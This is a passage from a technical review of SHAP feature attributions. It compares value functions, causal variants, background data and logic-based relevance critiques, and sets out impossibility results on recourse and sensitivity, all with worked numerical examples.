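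Conditional scores are also difficult to estimate. The obvious method is to average the predictions for all records that match the known values, but exact matches are rare when features are continuous. Sundararajan and Najmi show that if every value of the case is unique in the data, all features get the same score, whatever the model does. Once any one feature is known, the only matching record is the case itself, so the first feature in each order gets the entire difference. Each feature comes first equally often, so their average scores are equal. The applicant would get 8 for her debts and 8 for her job.

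Analysts can accept records that match only approximately, but in the diabetes data the scores changed with how close the match had to be. Other methods fit a second model to the relations between features. Aas and colleagues use normal distributions and weighted averages of similar records, while Frye and de Mijolla's group trains neural networks. *A Comparative Study of Methods for Estimating Conditional Shapley Values* (2023) sorts the methods into six classes. In all of them, an error in the estimated relations causes an error in the explanation, even if the analyst has perfect access to the model being explained.

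### Which value function is right?

Janzing and colleagues defend the interventional function on causal grounds. They distinguish a person's real features from the numbers entered into the model. Only the entered numbers cause the output, however the real features affect one another. To measure the effect of one number, they argue, one should set it by hand and leave the others distributed as they were, as the interventional function does. On this view, KernelSHAP's shortcut computes the right quantity by accident, and researchers who try to improve it with conditional estimates make it worse.

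Aas and colleagues, who are among those researchers, take the conditional definition as correct and warn that KernelSHAP's explanations may be very wrong when features are dependent, even if the model is linear. Both groups ran experiments to support their views, but the results could not settle which definition is correct because each group measured accuracy against its own. Janzing and colleagues used βᵢ(xᵢ − E[Xᵢ]), which is the interventional score for a linear model, while Aas and colleagues used the conditional score.

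Frye and de Mijolla's group prove that if a model predicts as well as the data allow, its conditional value function is the probability of the outcome given the known features, which doesn't depend on the model. To check this, they took a random forest that predicts LSD use from the use of ten other drugs, and trained a separate forest on each of the 1,024 subsets of those drugs. The average gain in accuracy from adding a drug to the inputs agreed with its conditional score in the original forest. Conditional scores for a good model therefore mostly describe the data, which is a strength or a weakness depending on whether the reader wants to understand the data or the model.

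Chen and colleagues conclude that the choice should depend on the purpose. Their first experiment used a model of loan defaults. For each applicant, they ranked the features by score and, in that order, set up to ten of them to their averages, one at a time. The predicted risk fell much further with the interventional ranking. This was almost certain to happen, because in a linear model the interventional score is the amount by which the output changes when the feature moves to its average.

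In the other, more informative experiment, Chen and colleagues took gene measurements from leukaemia patients and simulated a drug response that depended on 40 of 1,000 genes. They then fitted a sparse linear model, which tends to use one gene from a correlated group and leave out the rest. Ranking genes by conditional scores recovered more of the 40 than ranking them by interventional scores. But interventional scores did about as well once the researchers switched to a kind of regression that spreads weight over correlated genes. Fitting that regression took seconds, whereas preparing the conditional scores took six hours.

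*Rational Shapley Values* (2021) draws a similar distinction. Someone reconstructing a model's decision boundary need not worry about impossible cases such as teenage grandmothers, while someone explaining a whole system in use should. An analyst can also report both kinds of score, as *Statistical and Structural Approaches to Algorithmic Fairness* (2026) does for models of US census data. Chen and colleagues' position is the most convincing of these, but it makes a chart of SHAP scores ambiguous unless the chart names its value function. A high bar could mean that the model uses the feature, or only that the feature is associated with something the model uses.

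Sundararajan and Najmi regard the Shapley uniqueness theorem as meaningless for explanations, because the conditional, interventional and single-baseline versions are all Shapley values yet give very different results.

### Adding causal knowledge

Neither value function distinguishes features that cause one another in the world from features that are merely correlated. Frye, Rowat and Feige (2019), in *Asymmetric Shapley values*, address this by dropping the symmetry axiom and averaging only over orders in which known causes come before their effects. They use the conditional function throughout, because mixing values from different census records can produce impossible combinations, such as a husband who has never married. If x₁ causes x₂ in the coin example, the only permitted order reveals x₁ first, so x₁ gets the full 0.5 under both twin models.

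In a test on census data, a neural network predicted whether a person earns more than $50,000. Sex had a fairly small ordinary score. When the calculation had to add age, sex, race and native country before marital status, education, occupation and the rest, sex received the largest score. Much of its influence on the prediction runs through those later features, so the ordinary scores had credited that influence to them.

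Heskes, Claassen and colleagues (2020), in *Causal Shapley Values*, keep all the orders and change the value function instead:

v(S) = E[f(X) | do(X_S = x_S)] − E[f(X)]

The "do" means that someone intervenes in the world to set the known features. This changes whatever those features affect, but not what causes them. Janzing and colleagues use the same notation for setting a model's inputs, which leaves the other inputs unchanged, so the word "interventional" can easily mislead.

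Heskes and colleagues' example is a model that predicts bicycle rentals from temperature alone, while the season affects the temperature. Suppose each degree adds 10 rentals and the yearly average is 12 degrees, with a winter average of 4 and an autumn average of 15. On a day at 13 degrees, the prediction is 10 rentals above average, and the methods divide them as follows:

| Method | Winter day: season, temperature | Autumn day: season, temperature |
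|---|---|---|
| Interventional | 0, 10 | 0, 10 |
| Causal | −40, 50 | 15, −5 |
| Asymmetric | −80, 90 | 30, −20 |

The interventional scores are identical for the two days. The other methods give different scores because 13 degrees is warm for winter and cool for autumn. Ordinary conditional scores would match the causal row here, but they would also credit a feature that only shares a cause with the one the model uses. For example, if a genetic trait makes people prone to both obesity and sleep apnoea, and a model uses only apnoea, conditional scores credit obesity but causal scores do not.

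All this requires causal knowledge that analysts often lack, and the scores depend on it. Heskes and colleagues show this for asymmetric scores with a model that returns 1 when exactly one of two independent coin flips is 1. When the model returns 1, each flip normally scores 1/4. If the analyst specifies that the first flip precedes the second and has a causal effect of zero strength on it, the scores become 0 and 1/2. Kumar and colleagues consider this dependence on prior knowledge a significant limitation.

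### Can one drop a feature with a small average score?

Researchers often discard the features with the lowest average absolute scores. In *How to safely discard features based on aggregate SHAP values*, Bhattacharjee, Frohnapfel and von Luxburg (2025) show that this is not safe for interventional scores. In their example, the data lie on a ring and the function depends on both features, but the first feature's score is exactly zero at every point on the ring.

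The same effect fits into four equally likely records, (1, 0), (−1, 0), (0, 1) and (0, −1), with the model

f = x₁ · (1 − 4x₂²)

On each of these records the output equals x₁. For the record (1, 0), if only x₁ = 1 is known, the program fills in x₂ from the data. Half the time x₂ is 0 and the output is 1, and half the time x₂ is 1 or −1 and the output is −3, so the average is −1. If only x₂ = 0 is known, the average is 0, the same as the baseline. So x₁ adds −1 when it comes first and 1 when it comes second, and its score is the average of the two, 0. It also scores 0 on the other three records, and x₂ gets all the credit. An analyst who dropped x₁ could no longer tell (1, 0), where the output is 1, from (−1, 0), where it is −1.

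The outputs of −3, which hide the effect of x₁, occur only at impossible combinations such as (1, 1). Bhattacharjee and colleagues therefore compute scores at these combinations too. At (1, 1), for example, x₁ scores −2. They prove that a feature is irrelevant to the model over all combinations of individually observed values, possible or not, if and only if its score is zero at every one of them. In practice, the analyst shuffles each column of the dataset separately to break all relations between features, runs KernelSHAP on the shuffled data, and averages the scores as usual.

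When scores are small but not zero, there is a bound on how much the feature can matter to the model. If the model has d features and outputs between 0 and 1, and a feature's average score over the shuffled distribution is at most ε, then some function that doesn't use that feature differs from the model by less than d²ε in mean square. A version of the bound for KernelSHAP adds a term for sampling error and holds even if KernelSHAP approximates the true Shapley values poorly.

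The bound is loose. A function that always returns 0.5 has a mean squared error of at most 0.25, so with 20 features the guarantee is useful only if ε is below 0.25/400, or about 0.0006. The bound also applies to the average difference over shuffled records, few of which may be realistic. Bhattacharjee and colleagues say that better methods exist for selecting features, and offer theirs to people who will use SHAP for this anyway.

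### Compared with whom?

Even after the value function is chosen, the scores depend on which records supply the missing values. Aas and colleagues give the example of a driver's predicted crash risk. SHAP usually explains how that risk differs from the average for everyone with a licence, whereas LIME compares it with the average for similar drivers. The background data determine what counts as normal, and Heskes and colleagues connect this choice to a theory from psychology that people explain an event by contrasting it with what they consider normal.

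Some methods use a single baseline record instead of a sample. Sundararajan and Najmi favour this version and prove a uniqueness theorem for it, but the theorem assumes the baseline has already been chosen. *Algorithms to estimate Shapley value feature attributions* (2022) warns that the baseline heavily influences the scores and that a neutral one may not exist. For instance, a baseline of all zeros represents a man or a woman depending on how gender is coded. *From Abstract to Actionable* (2025) notes that fixed replacement values can also produce unrealistic records.

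For the bank's applicant, three sets of background data give three different explanations of the same prediction of 39:

| Background data | Average debts | Average years in the job | Baseline | Score for debts | Score for job |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| All applicants | 30% | 6 | 23 | 10 | 6 |
| Approved applicants | 20% | 10 | 10 | 15 | 14 |
| People new to work | 45% | 1 | 40.5 | 2.5 | −4 |

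Her three years in the job count against her in the first two comparisons and in her favour in the last. All six scores are correct. If she asks why the bank turned her down when it accepted others, the relevant comparison is with the approved applicants. An analyst who uses a random sample of all applicants will answer a different question.

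## Can a feature that decides the prediction get a score of zero?

In the admissions model, a woman's gender and department both scored zero, although changing either would have changed the decision. Xuanxiang Huang and Joao Marques-Silva, computer scientists who work on logic-based explanations, argue that there are worse cases, where one feature determines the prediction by itself but scores zero, while a feature irrelevant to that prediction gets all the credit. They began the argument in *The Inadequacy of Shapley Values for Explainability* (2023) and developed it in later papers. The argument is about exact scores, so computing them more accurately would not fix the problem.

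They judge the scores by a standard from logic. For a given case, a set of feature values is sufficient if the model returns the same prediction for every input that has those values. The full set of values is always sufficient, so the interesting sets are the minimal ones, which stop being sufficient if any value is dropped. A feature is relevant if it belongs to at least one minimal sufficient set, and irrelevant otherwise.

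In *A Refutation of Shapley Values for Explainability*, Huang and Marques-Silva (2023) give an example with four yes-or-no features and the case (0, 0, 1, 1). The first and second values together guarantee the output, and so do the second and fourth. The third feature is in neither set, so it is irrelevant. Together, the minimal sets of features whose change can alter the prediction contain the same three relevant features.

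### A worked example

Suppose a model has two features, each 0 or 1, and all four inputs are equally likely.

| x₁ | x₂ | Output |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 0 | 1 | 0 |
| 0 | 0 | 4 |

The case to explain is (1, 1), where the output is 1. The value x₁ = 1 guarantees this output, but x₂ = 1 does not, because (0, 1) gives 0. The only minimal sufficient set is therefore {x₁}, so x₁ is relevant and x₂ is irrelevant.

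Computing the SHAP scores requires the expected output for each set of known features. The features are independent, so the interventional and conditional value functions are equal.

| Known features | Outputs averaged | Expected output |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1, 1, 0, 4 | 1.5 |
| x₁ | 1, 1 | 1 |
| x₂ | 1, 0 | 0.5 |
| Both | 1 | 1 |

If x₁ comes first, it moves the expected output from 1.5 to 1, a contribution of −0.5. If it comes second, it moves the expected output from 0.5 to 1, a contribution of 0.5. Its score is the average, 0. If x₂ comes first, it contributes 0.5 − 1.5 = −1, and if it comes second, it contributes 1 − 1 = 0, so its score is −0.5. The scores sum to −0.5, which is the prediction of 1 minus the baseline of 1.5, as they should.

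*The Explanation Game* (Marques-Silva, Huang and Létoffé, 2025) describes the family this example belongs to. The output is 1 whenever x₁ = 1, 1 + 2α at (0, 1), and 1 − 6α at (0, 0). For any nonzero α, x₁ scores 0 and x₂ scores α. The table above uses α = −0.5. With α = 100, the irrelevant feature, x₂, would score 100.

x₁ gets a score of zero because adding it to the set of known features always brings the expected output to 1, so its contribution is 1 minus the expected output before it was added. That earlier expected output depends on the outputs for x₁ = 0, and some choices of those outputs make the positive and negative contributions cancel.

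### The honors student

The two researchers also describe a hypothetical small college that predicts how many extracurricular activities each student will take up. The features are whether she is an honors student, whether her home is urban, and whether she studies humanities, arts or sciences. The prediction to be explained is one activity, for an honors student from an urban home who studies sciences. Two decision trees both predict one activity for every honors student and differ only in their predictions for arts students without honors. If all twelve kinds of student are equally common, the numbers below produce the result the researchers describe.

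| | First tree | Second tree |
|---|---|---|
| Output for all honors students | 1 | 1 |
| Output without honors, arts, urban home | 7 | 3 |
| Output without honors, arts, other home | 4 | 2 |
| Output for everyone else | 0 | 0 |
| **Her score for honors** | 0 | 0.28 |
| **Her score for urban home** | 0.08 | 0.03 |
| **Her score for sciences** | −0.50 | −0.22 |

Her honors status ranks last under the first tree, with a score of zero, while her field of study ranks first. Under the second tree, her honors status ranks first. Yet her honors status alone guarantees the same prediction in both trees. The ranking changes because of students who have neither her honors status nor her field.

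### Every yes-or-no function of four features

*Explainability is NOT a Game* (Marques-Silva and Huang, 2023) examines how often scores conflict with relevance across all functions that take four yes-or-no features and return 0 or 1, except the two constant ones. That leaves 65,534 functions, each with 16 possible cases. The table counts a function if the conflict occurs in at least one of its cases, and compares scores by absolute size.

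| Conflict | Functions | Share |
|---|---|---|
| An irrelevant feature has a nonzero score | 65,320 | 99.67% |
| An irrelevant feature outranks a relevant one | 40,448 | 61.72% |
| A relevant feature scores zero | 7,800 | 11.90% |
| An irrelevant feature outranks a relevant one of the same sign | 7,632 | 11.65% |
| A relevant feature scores zero while an irrelevant one does not | 2,592 | 3.96% |
| An irrelevant feature outranks all the others | 1,248 | 1.90% |

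Their example of the last conflict is a tree that returns 1 if x₁ = 0 and exactly one of the other three features is 1. For the case (0, 0, 0, 0), it returns 0 whatever the value of x₁, because x₂, x₃ and x₄ are all 0. So x₁ is irrelevant, but it scores 0.17 while the others score −0.12 each.

Marques-Silva and Huang reject a defence of these scores based on their signs. The output can be 1 only if x₁ = 0, so learning that x₁ = 0 raises the expected output. According to the defence, the positive score correctly shows this push away from the actual result of 0. They object that x₁ plays no part in producing the 0 or changing it. The defence also doesn't work for the functions in the fourth row, where the signs match.

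The shares look less alarming when counted by case. An irrelevant feature outranks all the others in 1,664 of 1,048,544 cases (0.16 per cent) and outranks some relevant feature in at most a tenth of them. The count also gives equal weight to every possible function, most of which look like random noise. Models trained on real data are a small and unusual selection of these functions, so the shares do not show how often a bank or a hospital would run into the problem. Huang and Marques-Silva have proved that the conflicts in this table can occur with any number of features above two or three, but their proof does not establish how often.

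The researchers also looked for the most extreme conflict, in which every relevant feature scores zero and every irrelevant one does not, but found it in none of the four-feature functions. It cannot happen when a single feature decides the prediction. Suppose x₁ = 1 guarantees an output of 1 in a model that can return only 0 or 1. Adding x₁ brings the expected output to 1, the maximum, so its contribution is never negative, and it is positive when x₁ is added first. Its score must therefore be above zero. If x₁ = 1 guarantees an output of 0 instead, the same reasoning shows that its score must be below zero.

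The worked example avoids this obstacle because its prediction of 1 lies between the other outputs, 0 and 4.

### Regression and smooth models

A feature that decides the prediction can also get a score of zero when the model outputs a probability, which is what analysts often explain for a classifier. Dividing the outputs in the worked example by 4 gives a model that returns a probability of 0.25 whenever x₁ = 1, and otherwise 0 or 1. Its scores at (1, 1) are 0 and −0.125. This version avoids the objection that 0, 1 and 4 are just names for classes and so can't meaningfully be averaged, because a probability is a real quantity that can lie between 0 and 1. Marques-Silva and colleagues acknowledge that their early examples are open to that objection.

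The later papers answer the objection with regression models, whose outputs are already quantities. *Towards Trustable SHAP Scores* (Létoffé, Huang and Marques-Silva, 2025) uses a small regression tree from the same family, with α = 0.25. The tree returns 1 when x₁ = 1, 1.5 at (0, 1) and −0.5 at (0, 0), so at (1, 1) the score is 0 for x₁ and 0.25 for x₂.

For regression, the definition of relevance needs a tolerance, because an output that changes from 1 to 1.0001 has hardly changed. Létoffé and colleagues count two outputs as the same if they differ by at most 0.5. This must be a slip, because 1 and 1.5 then count as the same output, which makes x₂ = 1 sufficient too, so x₂ is no longer irrelevant. The example works with any smaller tolerance.

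A tree can return only a few different values. To show that this does not cause the zero score, Marques-Silva and colleagues built a model with two features, each spread evenly between −0.5 and 1.5. The model returns x₁ if x₁ is at least 0.5. Otherwise, it returns x₂ − 2 if x₂ is below 0.5 and x₂ + 1 if it is not. At (1, 1), the scores are again 0 for x₁ and 0.5 for x₂, even though x₁ alone fixes the output at 1.

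This model still has a sudden jump at x₁ = 0.5, but *Towards Rigorous Explainability by Feature Attribution* (2026) presents a family of continuous models with misleading scores. Even a much stronger requirement than continuity does not remove the problem. A model is Lipschitz if there is a fixed limit K such that moving the input by a distance d never changes the output by more than K × d. Engineers value this property because it stops tiny changes to the input from causing large changes in the output. Now let x₁ and x₂ be spread evenly between 0 and 1, and let

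f(x₁, x₂) = 1 + (1 − x₁)(3 − 4x₂)

This formula gives the same four outputs as the worked example at its corners and varies smoothly between them. The expected output is 1.5 with nothing known, 1 if x₁ = 1 is known, and 0.5 if x₂ = 1 is known. The scores at (1, 1) are therefore 0 for x₁ and −0.5 for x₂, as before. The slope never exceeds 3 in the direction of x₁ or 4 in the direction of x₂, so the model is Lipschitz with K = 5. Dividing the second term by 1,000 shrinks K to 0.005 and the score for x₂ to −0.0005, but x₁ still scores zero.

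### Do the examples depend on uniform inputs?

All these calculations assume that every input is equally likely, which is never true of real data. Huang and Marques-Silva defend this assumption only by saying that a uniform distribution is enough for their purposes, and Létoffé and colleagues say the same.

The worked example shows how much depends on it. Let p be the share of records with x₁ = 1 and q the share with x₂ = 1, still independent. The scores at (1, 1) become

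φ₁ = (1 − p)(2q − 1) and φ₂ = −2(1 − p)(1 − q)

The score for x₁ is now zero only if q is exactly one half (or if every record has x₁ = 1). With p = 0.5 and q = 0.6, x₁ scores 0.1 and x₂ scores −0.4. An exact zero is a coincidence, but x₂ wrongly outranks x₁ whenever q is below three quarters. Changing the model can also restore the zero for any other value of q. If q is 0.6, an output of 5 instead of 4 at (0, 0) is enough.

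Even if the objection is right, a deciding feature can still score zero or rank last. The objection is relevant to how often this happens in practice, which the uniform examples cannot show.

*Refutation of Shapley Values for XAI* (2023) considers another objection, that Shapley values for models can be defined in other ways. Létoffé and colleagues answer it for the definition that uses a single baseline record. Their model returns 1 if x₁ = 1 and 2x₂ otherwise. With (0, 0) as the baseline and (1, 1) as the case, x₁ contributes 1 if it comes first and 1 − 2 = −1 if it comes second, which averages to a score of 0. x₂ is irrelevant because the model returns 1 whenever x₁ = 1, but it contributes 2 if it comes first and 0 if it comes second, so it scores 1.

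### What the scores report correctly

The best defence of SHAP is that its scores in these examples are true. In the worked example, someone who knows nothing about the case should expect an output of 1.5, and someone who knows only that x₂ = 1 should expect 0.5. The score of −0.5 for x₂ is half of that drop, because x₂ comes first in only half of the orders. Similarly, under the first of the college's trees, someone who does not yet know that a student has honors can learn a good deal about her likely number of activities from her field.

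The examples do not violate any axiom either. The dummy property guarantees a score of zero to a feature that has no effect, which *Statistical and Structural Approaches to Algorithmic Fairness* defines to mean that changing the feature leaves the output the same at every possible input. The irrelevant x₂ does not meet this condition, since changing it can change the output from 4 to 0 when x₁ = 0. The property also does not imply its converse. As *Null importance* (2026) points out, a score of zero does not prove that a feature has no effect.

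The examples refute a claim about how to read the scores, which Marques-Silva and Huang quote from Štrumbelj and Kononenko, who used Shapley values to explain predictions in 2010. According to the claim, a feature with no influence on the prediction gets a contribution of zero, and the contributions reflect any effect a feature has on the output. The first statement is true if "the prediction" means the model's output in general, and false if it means the output for the case at hand. The second is false on either reading, because x₁ has an effect and its score is zero.

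*Refutation of Shapley Values for XAI* argues that the scores also disagree with adversarial examples, which are small changes to an input that alter the model's output, so the criticism does not rest on logical relevance alone. In the worked example, changing x₁ alone alters the output at (1, 1), but changing x₂ alone does not. The paper adds that most of its examples have only one minimal sufficient set, so the results do not depend on a choice between longer and shorter explanations.

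However, relevance doesn't distinguish a feature that matters in half of all inputs from one that matters in a single input out of a million, and it doesn't account for whether that input could ever occur. Marques-Silva and Huang's examples support the conclusion that a SHAP score doesn't measure what decided a particular prediction. This is narrower than their own conclusion that Shapley values for explaining models are "fundamentally flawed".

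### Corrected scores

Létoffé and colleagues, who once blamed the Shapley value, now trace the conflicts to the value function and propose replacements for it. One gives a group of features the probability that the output stays the same when only those features are fixed. Another gives the group 1 if fixing its values is enough to guarantee the output, and 0 otherwise. For the worked example, the three value functions are as follows.

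| Known features | Expected output | Probability of the same output | Sufficient (1) or not (0) |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1.5 | 0.5 | 0 |
| x₁ | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| x₂ | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 |
| Both | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| **Scores for x₁ and x₂** | 0 and −0.5 | 0.5 and 0 | 1 and 0 |

The sufficiency version comes from the study of voting. In 1954, Shapley and Martin Shubik measured a voter's power by how often she turns a losing coalition into a winning one by joining it. Similarly, a feature earns credit when adding it turns an insufficient set into a sufficient one. Létoffé and colleagues prove that a feature's score is zero exactly when the feature is irrelevant. The method also works for classes without numerical order, since it only checks whether the output is the same. *Rigorous Feature Importance Scores based on Shapley Value and Banzhaf Index* (2025) extends this approach to a second measure of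 voting power, the Banzhaf index.

The new scores lack much of what people use SHAP for. They are never negative, so they cannot show whether a feature pushed the prediction up or down. They sum to 1 instead of to the prediction minus the baseline. Suppose the bank refuses anyone whose risk is above 30. The applicant with debts of 50 per cent and 3 years in the job has a risk of 39 and is refused. With 10 years in the job her risk would be 25, and with debts of 20 per cent it would be 24, so neither fact alone guarantees refusal. Both features are needed, so each scores ½, and the scores no longer show the difference between her 10 points for debts and 6 for employment.

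Sufficiency scores can also be much harder to compute than ordinary SHAP scores. For certain Boolean circuits, SHAP scores can be computed in time polynomial in the circuit's size, but computing sufficiency scores is NP-hard, so no efficient general method is known and probably none exists. Sufficiency scores can be computed quickly from a complete table of the model's inputs and outputs, but that table doubles in size with each added yes-or-no feature.

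The probability version takes less computation. sSHAP runs the ordinary SHAP software on a modified model that returns 1 if the output matches the prediction being explained and 0 if it doesn't. Létoffé and colleagues tested it on six decision trees with 112 cases in all. SHAP ranked an irrelevant feature above a relevant one in 43 cases, and sSHAP did so in none. But the trees were all non-Boolean and came from the researchers' own earlier collection of problem cases. If a model already returns only 0 or 1, the change can at most reverse the signs of the scores. In the four-feature tree described above, the irrelevant x₁ would still rank first.

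For larger models, Marques-Silva and colleagues offer nuSHAP, which estimates the sufficiency scores from a sample of inputs. It treats a set of values as sufficient if every sampled input with those values gets the prediction being explained. They compared its rankings with SHAP's on ten tabular datasets and on images of handwritten digits, giving both tools the same samples. Their measure of overlap runs from 0 to 1 and gives most weight to the top few features. With SHAP's scores ranked by absolute size, the average overlap was 0.84 on a dataset with four features, 0.08 on one with 85, and zero on the digits. On the digits, nuSHAP took 49 seconds on average and SHAP took 281, though SHAP was faster on several of the smaller datasets.

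Marques-Silva and colleagues conclude that SHAP's rankings were misleading in almost all of these tests, but their comparison treats nuSHAP's ranking as the correct one. Since the two tools define importance differently, a low overlap between their rankings shows that the definitions disagree in practice, but not which definition is more useful to readers.

They also describe nuSHAP as guaranteed not to mislead, but concede that its explanations are accurate for the sample and not necessarily for the model. The difference can matter even in the worked example. Suppose the sample contains every input except (0, 1). The only remaining input with a different output is (0, 0), and fixing x₂ = 1 rules it out. x₂ = 1 would then count as sufficient, just like x₁ = 1, and the irrelevant feature would get half of the credit.

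## Does a high score mean that changing the feature would change the outcome?

A person who gets a bad decision usually wants to know what to change, and may read the scores as suggestions. The bank's applicant scored 10 for her debts, so she may pay some of them off, hoping to lower the model's prediction or her actual chance of defaulting. The bank's model is linear, so its prediction would fall. With other models, changing a feature with a high score isn't guaranteed to lower even the prediction.

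Kumar and colleagues give an example with a single feature:

f(x) = 2 − (x − 1)²

Suppose a model predicts 2 − (x − 1)², where x is normally distributed with a mean of 0 and a variance of 1. The average of (x − 1)² is 2, so the average prediction is 0. A person with x = 1 gets a prediction of 2, and because x is the only feature, its score is the whole difference, +2. Any change to x would lower her prediction, because 2 is the highest value the model can return. Yet because her x is above average and its score is positive, she may think that raising x further would raise her prediction.

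| x | Prediction | Score | Effect of raising x by 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 | +1 |
| 1 | 2 | 2 | −1 |
| 2 | 1 | 1 | −3 |

The people with x = 0 and x = 2 have the same score, but one should raise x and the other should lower it. This model has no interactions, correlated features or off-distribution inputs. The score is misleading here only because it compares a person with the average, which doesn't show which way the output would move if she changed x from its current value.

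Even if the baseline is someone who got the decision the applicant wants, a feature's score may not show the effect of changing her value for that feature to that person's. Kumar and colleagues point out that the score averages this effect with other marginal contributions, which can hide it.

### An impossibility theorem

Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2022), in *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution*, prove a general result of this kind. They consider someone who sees the scores for one case and wants to know how the output would respond if a feature moved a limited distance up or down. Their theorem applies to any method with two properties:

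- Completeness: the scores sum to the prediction minus the baseline.
- Linearity: if the model is a sum of one-feature functions, each feature gets the score it would get if its own function were the whole model.

If a model is such a sum, the only possible score for feature j with these two properties is fⱼ(xⱼ) − E[fⱼ(Xⱼ)]. Integrated gradients and interventional SHAP scores have both. Conditional scores lack linearity when features are correlated, as when the applicant's debts scored 9.5 instead of 10. The theorem as stated does not cover them in that case. Conditional scores are still no better in the quadratic example, because the two value functions agree there.

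The theorem also needs some background records to lie outside the range of changes the person is asking about. Finally, the class of possible models must be rich enough to include ones that, near her case, behave in each of the ways she wants to tell apart and then continue in two straight pieces elsewhere. Neural networks of moderate size can do this, but linear models can't.

A small example shows why the theorem holds. Two models rate loan applicants by their savings, in thousands of dollars. Half of the background records have savings of 5 and half have 9. The applicant has savings of 5, and both models are linear from 6 to 9.

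| Savings | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 4 | 6 |
| 5 | 5 | 5 |
| 6 | 6 | 4 |
| 9 | 1 | 1 |
| **Average over the background data** | 3 | 3 |
| **Applicant's score for savings** | 2 | 2 |

Saving another thousand would raise her rating under model A and lower it under model B, but her score is 2 under both. The score can also change even if neither model changes near her case. For example, if both returned −15 at savings of 9, the average would be −5 and her score would be 10.

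Bilodeau and colleagues express this as a hypothesis test. The applicant needs a rule, possibly a random one, for deciding from her scores whether the rating rises or falls with savings. Suppose the rule gives "rises" with probability p when the score is 2. This is correct with probability p if the bank uses model A, and with probability 1 − p if it uses model B. The theorem concerns a rule's lowest success rate over all models where the rating rises with savings, and its lowest over all models where the rating falls. These two rates never sum to more than 1, which a coin toss achieves without using the scores.

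In this sense, the scores are no better than guessing. The theorem concerns the worst case over all models in the class, so it does not imply that people who rely on the scores are wrong half of the time. A rule might work for nearly every model that banks train and still fail on a pair like A and B. The theorem does show that the scores alone cannot justify the inference, so anyone who makes it needs some other reason to think that the rule does not fail on their model.

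Bilodeau and colleagues also look at averages over a very simple family of models, f(x) = axⁿ − x, with a drawn from a standard normal distribution. Take n = 2, the case x = 1, and background data with a mean of 0 and a mean square of 0.75. The score is (a − 1) − 0.75a = 0.25a − 1, which is positive only if a is above 4. The slope at x = 1 is 2a − 1, which is positive whenever a is above 0.5. For every a between 0.5 and 4, the score is negative although raising x would raise the output, and about 31 per cent of draws fall in that range. They prove that the signs disagree at least a quarter of the time if the mean of xⁿ is between 0.5 and 1. (The calculation also needs an assumption about the mean of x, which they leave out. With a mean of 0 the result holds.)

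### What happened with trained networks

To see whether networks trained on real data behave better than the worst case, Bilodeau and colleagues trained ten on each of eight public datasets. Five datasets were tables, on subjects such as credit approval and the origin of wines, and three were collections of images. For 20 test cases from each dataset, they moved one numerical feature or pixel at a time up and down by as much as 10 per cent of its range and recorded the network's output. They then tried to predict from the feature's score whether raising the feature would raise the output, and whether the output was unusually sensitive to the feature.

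They plotted the rate of correct alarms against the rate of false ones at 40 cut-offs for the score. Guessing gives a diagonal line, and the curves for SHAP and integrated gradients ran close to it in almost all the experiments. On some of the tables, LIME and the plain slope of the network did much better than guessing. So did SmoothGrad, which averages the slope over slightly altered copies of the case. On images, no method did much better than guessing.

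SHAP failed partly because the experiment took a high score to mean that raising the feature would raise the output. This rule fails even for a linear model. An applicant to the bank with debts of 20 per cent of her income has a debt score of 0.5 × (20 − 30) = −5, because her debts are below average, but more debt would still raise her predicted risk. If a feature is spread evenly around its average, the sign of its score matches the sign of its slope in only half of all cases. Dividing the scores by the distance from the average recovers the coefficients of the bank's model, but the experiment did not do this. Bilodeau and colleagues chose their rule because published applications use the scores in the same way, so the result is a fair test of that practice but weaker evidence about how much information the scores contain.

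SHAP performed close to chance in most cases on the test of sensitivity. This result is harder to explain away, because the test used only the size of the score, which in a linear model does tend to be larger for features with larger coefficients.

### Advice that jumps

Recourse is a change that would lead to a better decision. *Attribution-based Explanations that Provide Recourse Cannot be Robust* (Fokkema, de Heide and van Erven, 2022) proves that, for some continuous models, no attribution method, not even a non-additive one designed only for recourse, can both provide recourse and be robust. An attribution provides recourse if, wherever a person can get a good enough result by moving a limited distance, it points in a direction that achieves it. It is robust if it changes continuously, so that nearly identical people get nearly identical advice.

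The proof idea uses the model f(x) = x². Suppose a person can move x by up to 2 and wants to raise the output by at least 1. Moving right works if (x + 2)² − x² ≥ 1, which means that x is at least −0.75. By symmetry, moving left works if x is at most 0.75. People below −0.75 therefore have to go left, people above 0.75 have to go right, and people in between can go either way. An attribution that points the first group left and the second group right, and changes continuously, must be zero somewhere in between. A person at that point gets no direction, although either one would work.

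SHAP scores are continuous for this model, so they must sometimes fail to give recourse. If the background data have a mean square of 1, a person at x = −2 has a score of 4 − 1 = 3. If she takes the positive score as advice to raise x and raises it by 2, the output falls from 4 to 0. Lowering x by 2 would instead increase the output to 16.

Fokkema and colleagues also describe a model that checks profile pictures. It accepts a picture if the person is sufficiently brighter or darker than the background. When the two are equally bright, making the background either darker or lighter would help. For such a picture, the gradient methods gave every pixel a score of zero, SHAP gave every pixel a tiny negative score, and one version of LIME gave every pixel a large positive score. Making the whole picture brighter or darker doesn't change the contrast, so none of these explanations could help the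 user.

This theorem applies to every kind of attribution, so it is no reason to prefer another kind to SHAP. It also does little damage to recourse. Fokkema and colleagues regard recourse as the main goal and robustness as secondary, and they note that counterfactual explanations always provide recourse. These explanations give the closest input that would have got the desired decision. They change abruptly where two such inputs are equally close, but a person at that point can use either. Another solution is to report all the directions that work instead of one. For some models, recourse and robustness don't conflict at all. If the acceptable inputs form a convex region, meaning that a straight line between any two of them stays inside it, the closest acceptable input is always unique and moves continuously. Linear classifiers have this property.

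### Ask the model instead

One could reply that SHAP scores are meant to measure changes in the expected prediction, not slopes. In the quadratic example, learning x does raise the expected prediction by 2, so the score of +2 is correct. Kumar and colleagues themselves say that methods based on Shapley values are not explicitly meant to guide people's behavior.

This defends the mathematics but not the way people use it. Bilodeau and colleagues quote a 2021 study of cancer trials in which Liu and colleagues concluded, from Shapley values close to zero, that certain eligibility criteria had no effect on the hazard ratio for survival. That is a claim about what would happen if the criteria changed, and the theorem shows that this kind of claim is unreliable.

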